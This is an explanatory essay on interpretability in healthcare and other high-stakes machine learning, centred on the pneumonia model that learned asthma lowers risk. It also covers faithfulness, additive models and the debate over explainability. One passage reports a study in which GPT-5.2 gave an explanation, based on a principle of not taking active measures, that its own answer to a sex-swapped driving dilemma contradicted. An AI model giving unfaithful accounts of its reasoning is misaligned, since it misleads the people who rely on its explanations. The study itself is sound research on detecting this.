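# Why interpretability matters for machine learning in healthcare and other high-stakes fields

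## What interpretability means and the reasons given for it

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. People demand it most where a wrong output can lead to someone being injured, refused a loan or imprisoned. Researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1990s, but the term still has no agreed technical definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviewed papers that called their models interpretable and found that few defined the term and that their reasons for seeking interpretability were quite different.

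### What a model learns and what its score measures

Most models in practical use come out of supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each with an input (a CT scan, say, or a loan application) and a label, which is the right answer for that example (tumour or no tumour, repaid or defaulted). The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters θ. A loss function L puts a number on how far the prediction f(x; θ) lies from the label y, and training is a search for the θ that makes the sum of those numbers as small as possible:

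L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + L(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)

The developer then tries the model on examples that played no part in training. The share it gets right is its test accuracy.

Training accounts for what people want from the model only through that sum, and it can favor any pattern that lowers the sum, whatever the reason the pattern works. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a toy example in which the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs. A classifier may come to label every orange object a basketball, and it will score well on held-out photographs from the same collection. The sum also doesn't require that a person be able to follow f. One could add such a requirement, but *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) points out that how to state it formally is still an open question.

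For yes-or-no outcomes, medical papers often report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With an AUC of 0.8, if you draw one patient with the disease and one without it, the model gives the sick patient the higher score four times in five. The AUC measures little besides this ranking. The essay *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* objects that the AUC is based on the probability of a score given a patient's known disease status, whereas a doctor has the score and wants to know the probability of disease.

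### Interpretable models, explanations and faithfulness

The older edition of Molnar's widely cited textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives two definitions of interpretability in its chapter *Interpretability*. The first, from literature on explanation that draws on psychology, is how well a human can understand the cause of a decision. The second, from machine learning, is how consistently a human can predict the model's result. The second has the advantage that you can test it by giving someone an input and asking what the model will do.

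Developers can make a model's predictions understandable in two ways. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough in form for a person to read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a list of three if-then rules that uses only age and number of past crimes to predict whether someone will be arrested again. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. The other way is to leave a complicated model as it is and apply a separate method to its outputs to produce a post hoc explanation. One kind of post hoc explanation is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Another is a small, simple model fitted to imitate the large one.

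Rudin thinks it is a mistake to rely on post hoc explanations wherever the stakes are high. An imitation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even when their predictions agree, the imitation can misdescribe how the original works. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both inputs correlate with race in the American data, so an imitation could reproduce most predictions with the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black", and a judge who read it would wrongly believe that the model uses race.

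Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls a trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for tabular data with meaningful columns. She reports that on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while being able to read the results and reprocess the data brought much larger gains. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, see a frequent conflict and give image analysis as their example. Rudin partly agrees, since she allows that deep networks have major advantages in vision and claims only that some forms of interpretability are still possible there. Lipton notes that even simple types of model can be hard to read, since a linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough list of rules, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

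Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a particular applicant did not get a loan, and a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. The scope needed depends on who is asking. Murdoch and colleagues observe that a doctor diagnosing a single patient needs different information from an engineer who wants to know whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

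Most of the trouble comes from the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation reports what actually determined the output, and a plausible one convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the model's real reasoning. They also show why an improvement in users' decisions does not prove that explanations are faithful. In their example, a system highlights words in a text as its "reasons", but it picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

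Large language models, which answer in ordinary language, produce fluent reasons on request, so the question has become more pressing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 of them. In one of their tasks a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then has to guess what the first will answer for a similar patient who differs in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

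(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations that raise the accuracy of guesses from 80% to 86% score 30%, because they close 0.06 of the 0.20 gap to perfect accuracy. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%, so they did carry information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer let four men die instead of four women, and its explanation was based on a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, its answer was to swerve, which contradicts that principle.

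That is useful evidence, though it measures something slightly different from strict faithfulness, since Rudin's rule about race would also help an observer predict the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A person can also misread even a faithful explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) attributes part of the continuing criticism of these methods to outputs that do not mean what a non-expert would naturally take them to mean.

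### The argument from incompleteness

The standard argument for wanting an explanation from a model that already scores well comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). It starts from the fact that people want more from a system than accurate predictions. They want it to be safe, for example, and not to discriminate. Nobody can write a full definition or a full list of tests for some of these goals. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a partly self-driving car has to behave well, and lenders cannot list every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. A goal that nobody can write down cannot be included in the loss function or the test score, so training will not aim at it and a good score is no evidence that the system achieves it. People therefore have to look at the system's reasoning and judge whether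 it is sound by the standard they could not formalise.

They call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. The estimated position of a missile is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and calculate with it. A model trained on few patients is uncertain in the same way, and training it on more patients would reduce that uncertainty. Incompleteness causes a bias of unknown size, which more data of the same kind does not reduce.

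Doshi-Velez and Kim give five situations in which they expect a problem to be incompletely specified. In scientific understanding, the goal is knowledge, which has no complete definition. In safety, there are too many possible failures to list or test. In ethics, fairness may be too abstract to encode, and even a developer who encodes protection for certain groups may overlook a bias that nobody had thought of. In the fourth situation, mismatched objectives, the model optimises a proxy for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the treatment. The fifth is a trade-off between objectives such as privacy and prediction quality. Unlike in the other situations, both objectives may be fully defined, but how much of one to give up for the other is left unspecified.

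The chapter *Importance of Interpretability* in the older edition of Molnar's book illustrates this gap with a loan model. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay and also has a duty not to discriminate, but the loss function covers only repayment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers, 900 from the majority and 100 from a minority, and its loss counts every mistake as one. Each model would have approved 50 people who defaulted and refused 50 who repaid, so each has a loss of 100 and an accuracy of 90%. Model A wrongly refuses 45 majority borrowers and 5 minority borrowers, which is 5% of each group. Model B wrongly refuses 20 and 30, which is about 2% of the majority and 30% of the minority. Training on this loss would not favor Model A, even with ten times as many borrowers and the same pattern of errors.

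The bank could add a second term to the loss that penalises the difference between the groups, and for this one duty that would close much of the gap. It would first have to pick a definition of fairness, and it would still have no protection against a bias it had not thought to measure. An explanation might help reveal such a bias, for instance by showing that model B relies heavily on postcode. However, a table of mistakes by group would have revealed the problem with model B without any explanation. The explanation adds a possible cause, but only if it is faithful.

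The final step of the argument is its weakest, because showing that test scores are not enough does not show that reading the model's reasons will fill the gap. The argument's proponents claim only that explanations are "one of ways" to make such gaps visible, and they acknowledge that research on fairness and privacy flourished once people had formalised those criteria, with no need for interpretability. In a recent restatement, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) hold that knowing why a model behaves as it does can matter as much as measuring what it does, provided that interpretability methods produce claims that others can reproduce and could prove false.

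### The textbook list

The longest list of reasons in general use is probably the one in *Importance of Interpretability*. The chapter opens with a line it attributes to Doshi-Velez and Kim, to the effect that one number, accuracy for instance, captures only part of what most practical tasks demand. The line is a fair summary of their view, but it does not appear in the final version of their paper. Seven reasons follow:

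- Curiosity and learning: people revise their picture of the world when something surprises them, and a model that gives only predictions keeps what it has found to itself.
- Finding meaning: someone whose loan application fails unexpectedly wants to reconcile the refusal with what they believed, for which one main cause may be enough.
- Safety: if an explanation shows that a cyclist detector relies mostly on seeing two wheels, an engineer will think to check bicycles with side bags that hide part of the wheels.
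- Detecting bias: models pick up prejudices from their training data, and an explanation can bring these to light.
- Social acceptance: people take more readily to a machine that explains itself, as the author did to his robot vacuum cleaner.
- Persuasion: an explanation can change what its recipient believes and does, which may suit the explainer better than the recipient.
- Debugging: a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves turned out to be responding to snow in the background, which told its developers what to fix.

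The chapter then lists five properties that are easier to check once a model can explain its decisions: fairness, privacy (the protection of sensitive information), robustness (small changes in the input should not produce large changes in the output), causality (the model should pick up only causal relationships) and trust. The case for explanations is stronger for some of these properties than for others. A tester can measure robustness without an explanation by changing inputs slightly and watching the outputs. For privacy, the chapter does not describe how an explanation would reveal a leak.

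Causality is the most misleading of these reasons, because a readable model can seem to show what causes an outcome when it doesn't. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) argues that a model trained to minimise prediction error gives no causal understanding, however transparent it is. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. The coefficient is easy to read, but it isn't reliable evidence of what the vaccine does.

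The third and current edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, last updated in March 2025 according to its Leanpub page, replaces this list with three goals in a new chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*. The old page is still online. The first goal is to improve the model, which now includes debugging and a footnote on the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk. The second is to justify the model and its predictions to the people who have to act on them, approve them or live with them, including an applicant who wants to contest a refused loan. The third is to discover insights, which replaces curiosity and learning. The chapter no longer treats social acceptance and persuasion as separate reasons, and it drops the list of five properties. Molnar also advises readers to check the model's performance before they settle on any goal. The new list is more practical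 because each goal is something a person would do with the explanation, but the old list is a better record of the reasons people give for interpretability.

### When an explanation is unnecessary

According to both sources, some models don't need explaining. One of the two exceptions Doshi-Velez and Kim allow is for systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences, such as those that place advertisements. Much of machine learning was developed on such tasks. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) mentions handwriting recognition and online advertising, and argues that habits formed there transfer badly to decisions where even one error may be unacceptable. The stakes can also change while the model stays the same. *Importance of Interpretability* gives the hypothetical example of Mike, who predicts his friends' next holidays for fun and owes nobody an explanation until he builds a business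 on the predictions.

The other exception is for problems that people have studied so well, and systems they have validated so thoroughly in real use, that they trust the output even though it is imperfect. Examples range from sorting post by postal code to aircraft collision avoidance, where the stakes are high. On this view, high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. A long enough record of performance under the conditions of actual use can take the place of an explanation, which is a large concession for medicine.

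Molnar's older edition adds a third case, in which explanations do harm because they teach people to game the system. If applicants learn that more than two credit cards lower their score, they can return the third card, get the loan and order a new card afterwards, no likelier to repay than before. He adds that this works only where an input is a stand-in for the cause and not the cause itself, so the better remedy may be to choose better inputs. (His other example, Google Flu Trends, which missed flu outbreaks when people's searches changed, seems to belong elsewhere, since nobody was trying to fool it.)

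Gaming a credit score matters less if the tricks used to raise it also improve a person's ability to pay. In the original version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton wrote that the usual tricks "do not fundamentally change" this ability, but in the magazine version he wrote that they may. If they do, publishing the scoring rule would help people become better borrowers, and keeping it secret would prevent that.

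### One word for several aims

Lipton accepts much of the incompleteness argument, including the claim that people ask for interpretations when the formal objective differs from the real one. But he objects that they then speak as if they all wanted the same thing. Trust, the reason papers give most readily, can mean several things. If trusting a model means expecting it to predict accurately, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, an explanation may produce that feeling whether or not it is justified. Trust may also mean confidence that the model will serve both the real goal and the measured one. A police force could rely on a model to forecast recorded crime and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in the records, or for the effect of sending more officers to the same streets. Finally, trust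 can mean being willing to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Nothing is lost by handing control to a model that errs only where people also err, but a model that fails on cases people find easy needs human supervision, even if it is more accurate on average.

Each of these needs different evidence, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. The first needs a test score, the second a questionnaire, the third a study of the model in use, and the fourth a case-by-case comparison of the model's errors with people's.

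Interpretability itself also covers several distinct properties. Lipton distinguishes between being able to work through a whole model by hand, being able to say what each part of it means, and being able to prove that its training procedure will settle on a unique answer. A linear model can have the third property and lack the first two. He therefore asks anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean, and anyone who offers post hoc explanations to name an objective and show that the explanations achieve it. He also warns against pursuing the wrong objective, since transparent models might win over doctors in the short term but hold back better care in the long term.

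Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue that the evaluation should match the claim. If the claim is that an explanation helps doctors diagnose, the best evidence comes from testing whether doctors diagnose better with it. A simpler experiment with lay people can show which kinds of explanation are easy to follow. A mathematical proxy, such as the number of rules in a model, is useful only after experiments with people have shown that fewer rules help.

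Few researchers have tested their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had actually run one. The search would miss tests not mentioned in the title or abstract, so the true share is probably higher, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave it at 7%. Many of the tests simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. That may capture whether people feel at ease with an explanation, but it takes a separate experiment to find out whether the explanation would help them catch the model's mistakes.

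## The pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers risk

Probably the best-known medical argument for interpretability comes from a 1990s pneumonia project based at the University of Pittsburgh. Pneumonia affected more than 3 million Americans a year and led to over 900,000 hospital admissions in 1987, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Patients with a mild case are usually more comfortable at home, and treating them there costs far less. The project set out to build a model to identify patients whom doctors could safely send home.

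*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the tool the team had in mind, which a doctor would consult when unsure about a patient. Ideally, it would need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper. Above all, it had to be right when it suggested home treatment, and the clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among the patients it labelled low risk.

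### Why the team rejected its most accurate model

The main dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One kind learned if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk". To reach the 1% standard, Ambrosino and colleagues penalized labelling a patient who died as low risk far more heavily than failing to label a survivor low risk. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the rules labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, about a third of the total, and 15 of those had died.

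On one of the project's datasets the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain, hospitals usually put these patients straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care their risk would have been much higher than average. (The project's papers from 1995 and 1997 do not print the rule, so the story depends on this later account, but Caruana had worked on the project himself.)

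The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of adjustable weights. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, since the simpler rule learner had. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could inspect them for other patterns of this kind. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

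The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

The team ruled out the neural network because they had no way to list the errors they didn't know about, which is the incompleteness argument applied to a hospital. People often retell the story as if the asthma error itself had been the reason, but the team knew about that error and could repair it.

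They probably gave up less accuracy than the difference between 0.86 and 0.77. Those figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a different set of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths. After training on 1,601 patients, the best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 after training on only 1,200, so something went wrong with the larger set, possibly in how the method selected its inputs. On the same test patients, a set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the networks scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

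### How an accurate prediction becomes dangerous advice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that some hospitals treated 11,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom had asthma. Doctors sent 900 of the asthmatics to intensive care, where 5% died, and kept 100 on ordinary wards, where 20% died. Among the other 10,000 patients, 11% died. A model that has asthma among its inputs but not the treatment will learn the average for asthmatics:

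0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

This prediction is correct. Among new patients at the same hospitals, about 6.5% of asthmatics will die, as before, and ranking them as lower risk than everyone else will raise the model's AUC. But suppose a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, which includes all 1,000 asthmatics. If the death rate at home is 20%, as it is on the ordinary wards, 200 of them will die instead of 65.

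The model estimated P(death | asthma), the risk for asthmatics under the care they received in the past, and a test on past records checks only that estimate. Doctors need P(death | asthma, do(home)), the risk if they send the patient home, where "do" is causal inference notation for an action rather than an observation.

Adding the treatment to the inputs might not help. Suppose the 100 asthmatics on ordinary wards were the mildest cases and only 5% of them died. The records would then show the same death rate with and without intensive care, and the treatment would look useless even if it had saved many of the other 900. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give a real example from PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk built on the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. For one woman who smokes, it gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood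 pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. Advising her to stop would be a mistake. The predicted risk is probably higher with medication because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model.

Strictly speaking, intensive care is a mediator between asthma and survival, because asthma leads to patients getting intensive care, which improves their chance of survival. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) instead describes the hospitals' treatment policy as a confounder, which in statistics means a third factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome and so distorts the apparent link between them. The distinction matters for the choice of remedy, but under either description the model's prediction depends on treatment that a future patient may not get.

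The Pittsburgh team already knew about this weakness. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that, because their main dataset held only hospital patients, they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated much the same assumption two years earlier. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would avoid the assumption, but it would be unethical because it would send some severely ill people home.

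The team next used the dataset behind the 2005 study, which included people treated at home. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following such advice across American emergency departments could save about $1.5 billion a year. However, 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home. Cooper and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low risk, but that doesn't justify it for patients whose risk was low because they were in hospital. The study's broader definition of a bad outcome partly addresses this, because it included admission to intensive care for respiratory failure. A patient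 who survived only because of such care would not have been counted as a success.

### An additive model of the same patients

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 hospital patients in 2015 to see whether a readable model could be as accurate as the complicated ones. The data had 46 features for each patient, including age, existing diseases, blood tests and X-ray findings, and 10.86% of the patients had died. The model they used is a generalized additive model, which is a sum of separate curves, with some terms for pairs of features:

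g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which risks can be added. β₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two features together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms.

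The training procedure first builds a curve for each feature out of many small decision trees. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each could explain. Caruana and colleagues used held-out data to choose how many pairs to keep. They kept the top ten, which gave the model 56 terms. One of the pairs is age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Adding separate curves for age and cancer could not represent this pattern.

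Each curve shows how many points to add for a patient's value on the horizontal axis. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. The age curve gives −0.27 to patients under 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old who gets zero points from every other term has a total of −1.85, which converts to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.85), or about 14%. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one more point, which would raise the risk to about 30% or more. The curves explain the prediction faithfully because the model computes it from exactly this sum.

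Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several methods on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

| Model | Pneumonia death | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
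| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia, though all the scores in the table are within 0.02 of each other. The table omits the 1990s neural network, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the additive model.

Like its predecessors, the new model had learned that asthma lowers risk. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, which is that patients with these conditions may seek care earlier and receive more aggressive treatment. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern, although they had readable models. *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a later set of slides by Caruana, adds heart disease and obstructed airways to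 the list.

The curves also revealed oddities in the records. About 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for "normal or not measured", and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model therefore had no information about differences within that range, where most people's heart rates lie.

An expert can easily delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma adds points instead of subtracting them. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average predicted risk roughly unchanged. Caruana advises keeping suspicious features in the model during training and editing them afterwards. If the developers removed asthma before training, a related feature such as wheezing could pick up part of the same effect, where it would be harder to spot.

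Deciding what the edited term should be is harder. In the invented example, deleting the term would raise the predicted risk for asthmatics from 6.5% to roughly the overall average of 11%, but 20% of them would die without intensive care. The expert has to get the rest of the increase from another source, because it can't be found in the records.

The larger model in the readmission study was harder to read in full because it had more than 4,000 terms. The study used 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. Caruana and colleagues looked at only the six terms that added most to an individual patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the largest contributions came from 40 hospital stays in total, 19 of them in the past year. For another patient at similar risk, they came from drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy.

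These lists are faithful local explanations, and a doctor could use them. But the 1990s team wanted to check the whole model for dangerous patterns before using it on anyone, and checking over 4,000 graphs is a very large job. An error that affects a few patients could be in a graph that nobody checks.

### What reading the model can miss

The asthma term is an error only for some uses. In his slides, Caruana calls the original model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer that wants to predict how many asthmatic patients will die under the usual care is better off keeping the term, because correcting it would make the forecast less accurate. So someone who reads the model to check whether it is safe also has to know what decision it will support and whether that decision will change patients' care.

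Readers also have to find an error surprising to notice it in the graph. "Asthma lowers risk" stood out because it contradicts what doctors know. Suppose intensive care had been slightly less effective, and had reduced the asthmatics' average death rate only to 12%, just above the 11% for other patients. The term would then have shown asthma as a small extra risk. An expert would probably have accepted that, even though 20% of asthmatics would still have died without intensive care. This kind of error is nearly as dangerous as the original, and an expert can't detect it from the graph alone.

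The team could arguably have learned more from the neural network than they supposed. It had a limited number of inputs, so a tester could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record, seen how the prediction changed, and then done the same for every other condition. That would probably have revealed the asthma pattern, and perhaps the patterns for chest pain and lung disease too. This is a weaker check than reading an additive model, because a network can combine many inputs and an average over all patients can hide an effect confined to a few of them. Still, the team didn't need to go as far as claiming that "nobody could see inside" the network, and testers now have better tools for this kind of check.

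A causal analysis would have started from the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues use the pneumonia case to illustrate the common practice of ignoring treatment when building a model and then using its predictions to choose treatment. Such a model predicts risk "under current care", and a patient may be at low risk because that care is good. They see a similar problem in QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during the ten-year follow-up, so a low score does not guarantee a low risk without the drug.

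Using data only from patients who received the same treatment also causes problems. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to put new patients on it.

They propose that developers first name the decision and then estimate the risk under each option, such as "if we start this drug" and "if we don't". This requires assumptions about why past patients received the treatments they did. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tests this approach on the records of 4 million people in Britain. One problem it addresses is double counting at repeat visits. A blood pressure drug lowers blood pressure, which is an input, so a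 model that also subtracts the drug's effect counts the benefit twice. The proposed method keeps such inputs at the level they would have had without the drug. Its risk estimates stayed consistent from visit to visit, unlike those of an older method, and it separated high-risk from low-risk patients as well as the older method did.

This approach would have led the pneumonia team to the right question without anyone reading a model, and the 1995 and 1997 papers show that the team did ask it. But the readable rule identified asthmatics as a group in danger, while a general worry about hospital care would not have shown which patients were. Causal methods also need some variation in treatment. If every asthmatic in the records had gone to intensive care, no analysis of those records alone could show how asthmatics would do at home. It could only show that the records lacked this information,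 which would be a good reason not to let the model make decisions about asthmatics.

The two approaches therefore serve different purposes, and a hospital would want both. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) treats confusing forecasts with treatment effects as a continuing problem in newer models that follow patients over time. It recommends that developers explicitly report the risk of this confusion, even for models that predict very well under the care patients actually received.

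### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin argued in a 2019 journal article that a post hoc explanation imitates a model and can be wrong about it. This matters most when people are looking for errors they haven't thought of, as in the pneumonia case. The team would have learned something if a post hoc explanation of the neural network had listed asthma, but if it had left out chest pain, they could not have concluded that the network ignored chest pain, because the omission might have been a mistake in the explanation. An additive model doesn't have this problem, since its curves are what it computes.

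Rudin also argues that when many models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs as well. The pneumonia results support both claims. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) agrees with her about medicine in general.

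*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) compares the Explainable Boosting Machine, a newer version of the additive model, with XGBoost, a widely used black-box method, on tabular records. Here too, the additive model did at least as well on these three tasks. Its AUC was 0.928 against XGBoost's 0.927 in predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and 0.898 against 0.851 on heart disease. Both scored 0.981 on credit card fraud.

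The additive model's apparent clear win on the heart disease data is weak evidence that it performs better. Plain logistic regression scored 0.895 on the same data, and when Liyanage and Thayasivam trained the additive model themselves, it reached 0.887. The comparison figures come from the documentation of the software package that includes the additive model, so the package's developers had some interest in the outcome. Three datasets also can't show that a readable model will always perform as well as a less readable one, but they are a good reason to try one before assuming it won't. Caruana goes further in his slides, calling the trade-off "no longer true for tabular data".

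Additive models are much less helpful for images because they rely on each input meaning something by itself, as age and temperature do. The brightness of one pixel in an X-ray means almost nothing, so a curve for each pixel would be no easier to understand than the network it replaced. Bektaş and Gönen accept that simple scores and rules may lack accuracy on complex data, and they list imaging among the kinds of data for which it is still a challenge to combine readability with performance.

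They describe two designs that might help. One compares parts of a new image with typical examples the network has learned, so that a doctor can see which past cases the image resembles. The other first predicts features that people recognise, then bases its answer on those. Both give a doctor something to check, but neither lets the doctor inspect every step from the pixels to the answer, as one can with the asthma curve. A hospital that wants a model to read X-rays may therefore still have to choose between a more accurate network and a model it can check, as the Pittsburgh team thought it had to.

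## Medicines used before anyone knew how they worked

If a hospital chooses the more accurate network, its doctors will act on answers they can't explain. Doctors already do something similar with drugs. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used both drugs to argue that a doctor needs to know that a model's answer is reliable, but not how the model reached it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable. They found no consensus, but one side of the debate repeatedly cited London's argument.

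### London's argument

London first describes the view he rejects. On this view, people expect experts to justify their recommendations by pointing to causes. A structural engineer can do that by using knowledge of the site, materials and loads to calculate whether a bridge will stand. A deep network can't, because its developers don't build a theory of the disease into it, it learns only associations, and nobody can follow its calculations.

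London replies that medicine doesn't meet the engineer's standard either. Engineers can explain their decisions because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often don't know them. A doctor who prescribes lithium, for example, has good evidence that it helps but can't fully explain why.

Even when medicine has a theory of how a treatment works, the theory is often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials before approval fail there. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed this was false. London concludes that careful testing is often better evidence than the theory behind a treatment.

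He adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque. Their patients often differ from the people in the trials, so doctors adjust for factors such as age and other illnesses. It may be unclear what information they used or whether an equally qualified colleague would have agreed. On this view, relying on a network is not a radical departure from ordinary practice.

The next step concerns the cost of insisting on simple models. A less accurate model misses disease in some patients and sends others for unnecessary tests. Unless the simpler model has some benefit that makes up for this, London calls a blanket preference for it "a lethal prejudice". He doubts that there is such a benefit, because seeing which associations a model uses doesn't show which of them are causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of readmission. A doctor can read that rule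 and still have no idea what to do about it. (He takes the asthma rule as a reason to restrict what a model is used for, and not as a reason to make models readable.)

London therefore wants regulators to treat models much as they treat drugs. Regulators would approve a model only for specific tasks, after trials that compare it with current care on outcomes that matter to patients, and would keep checking it after approval.

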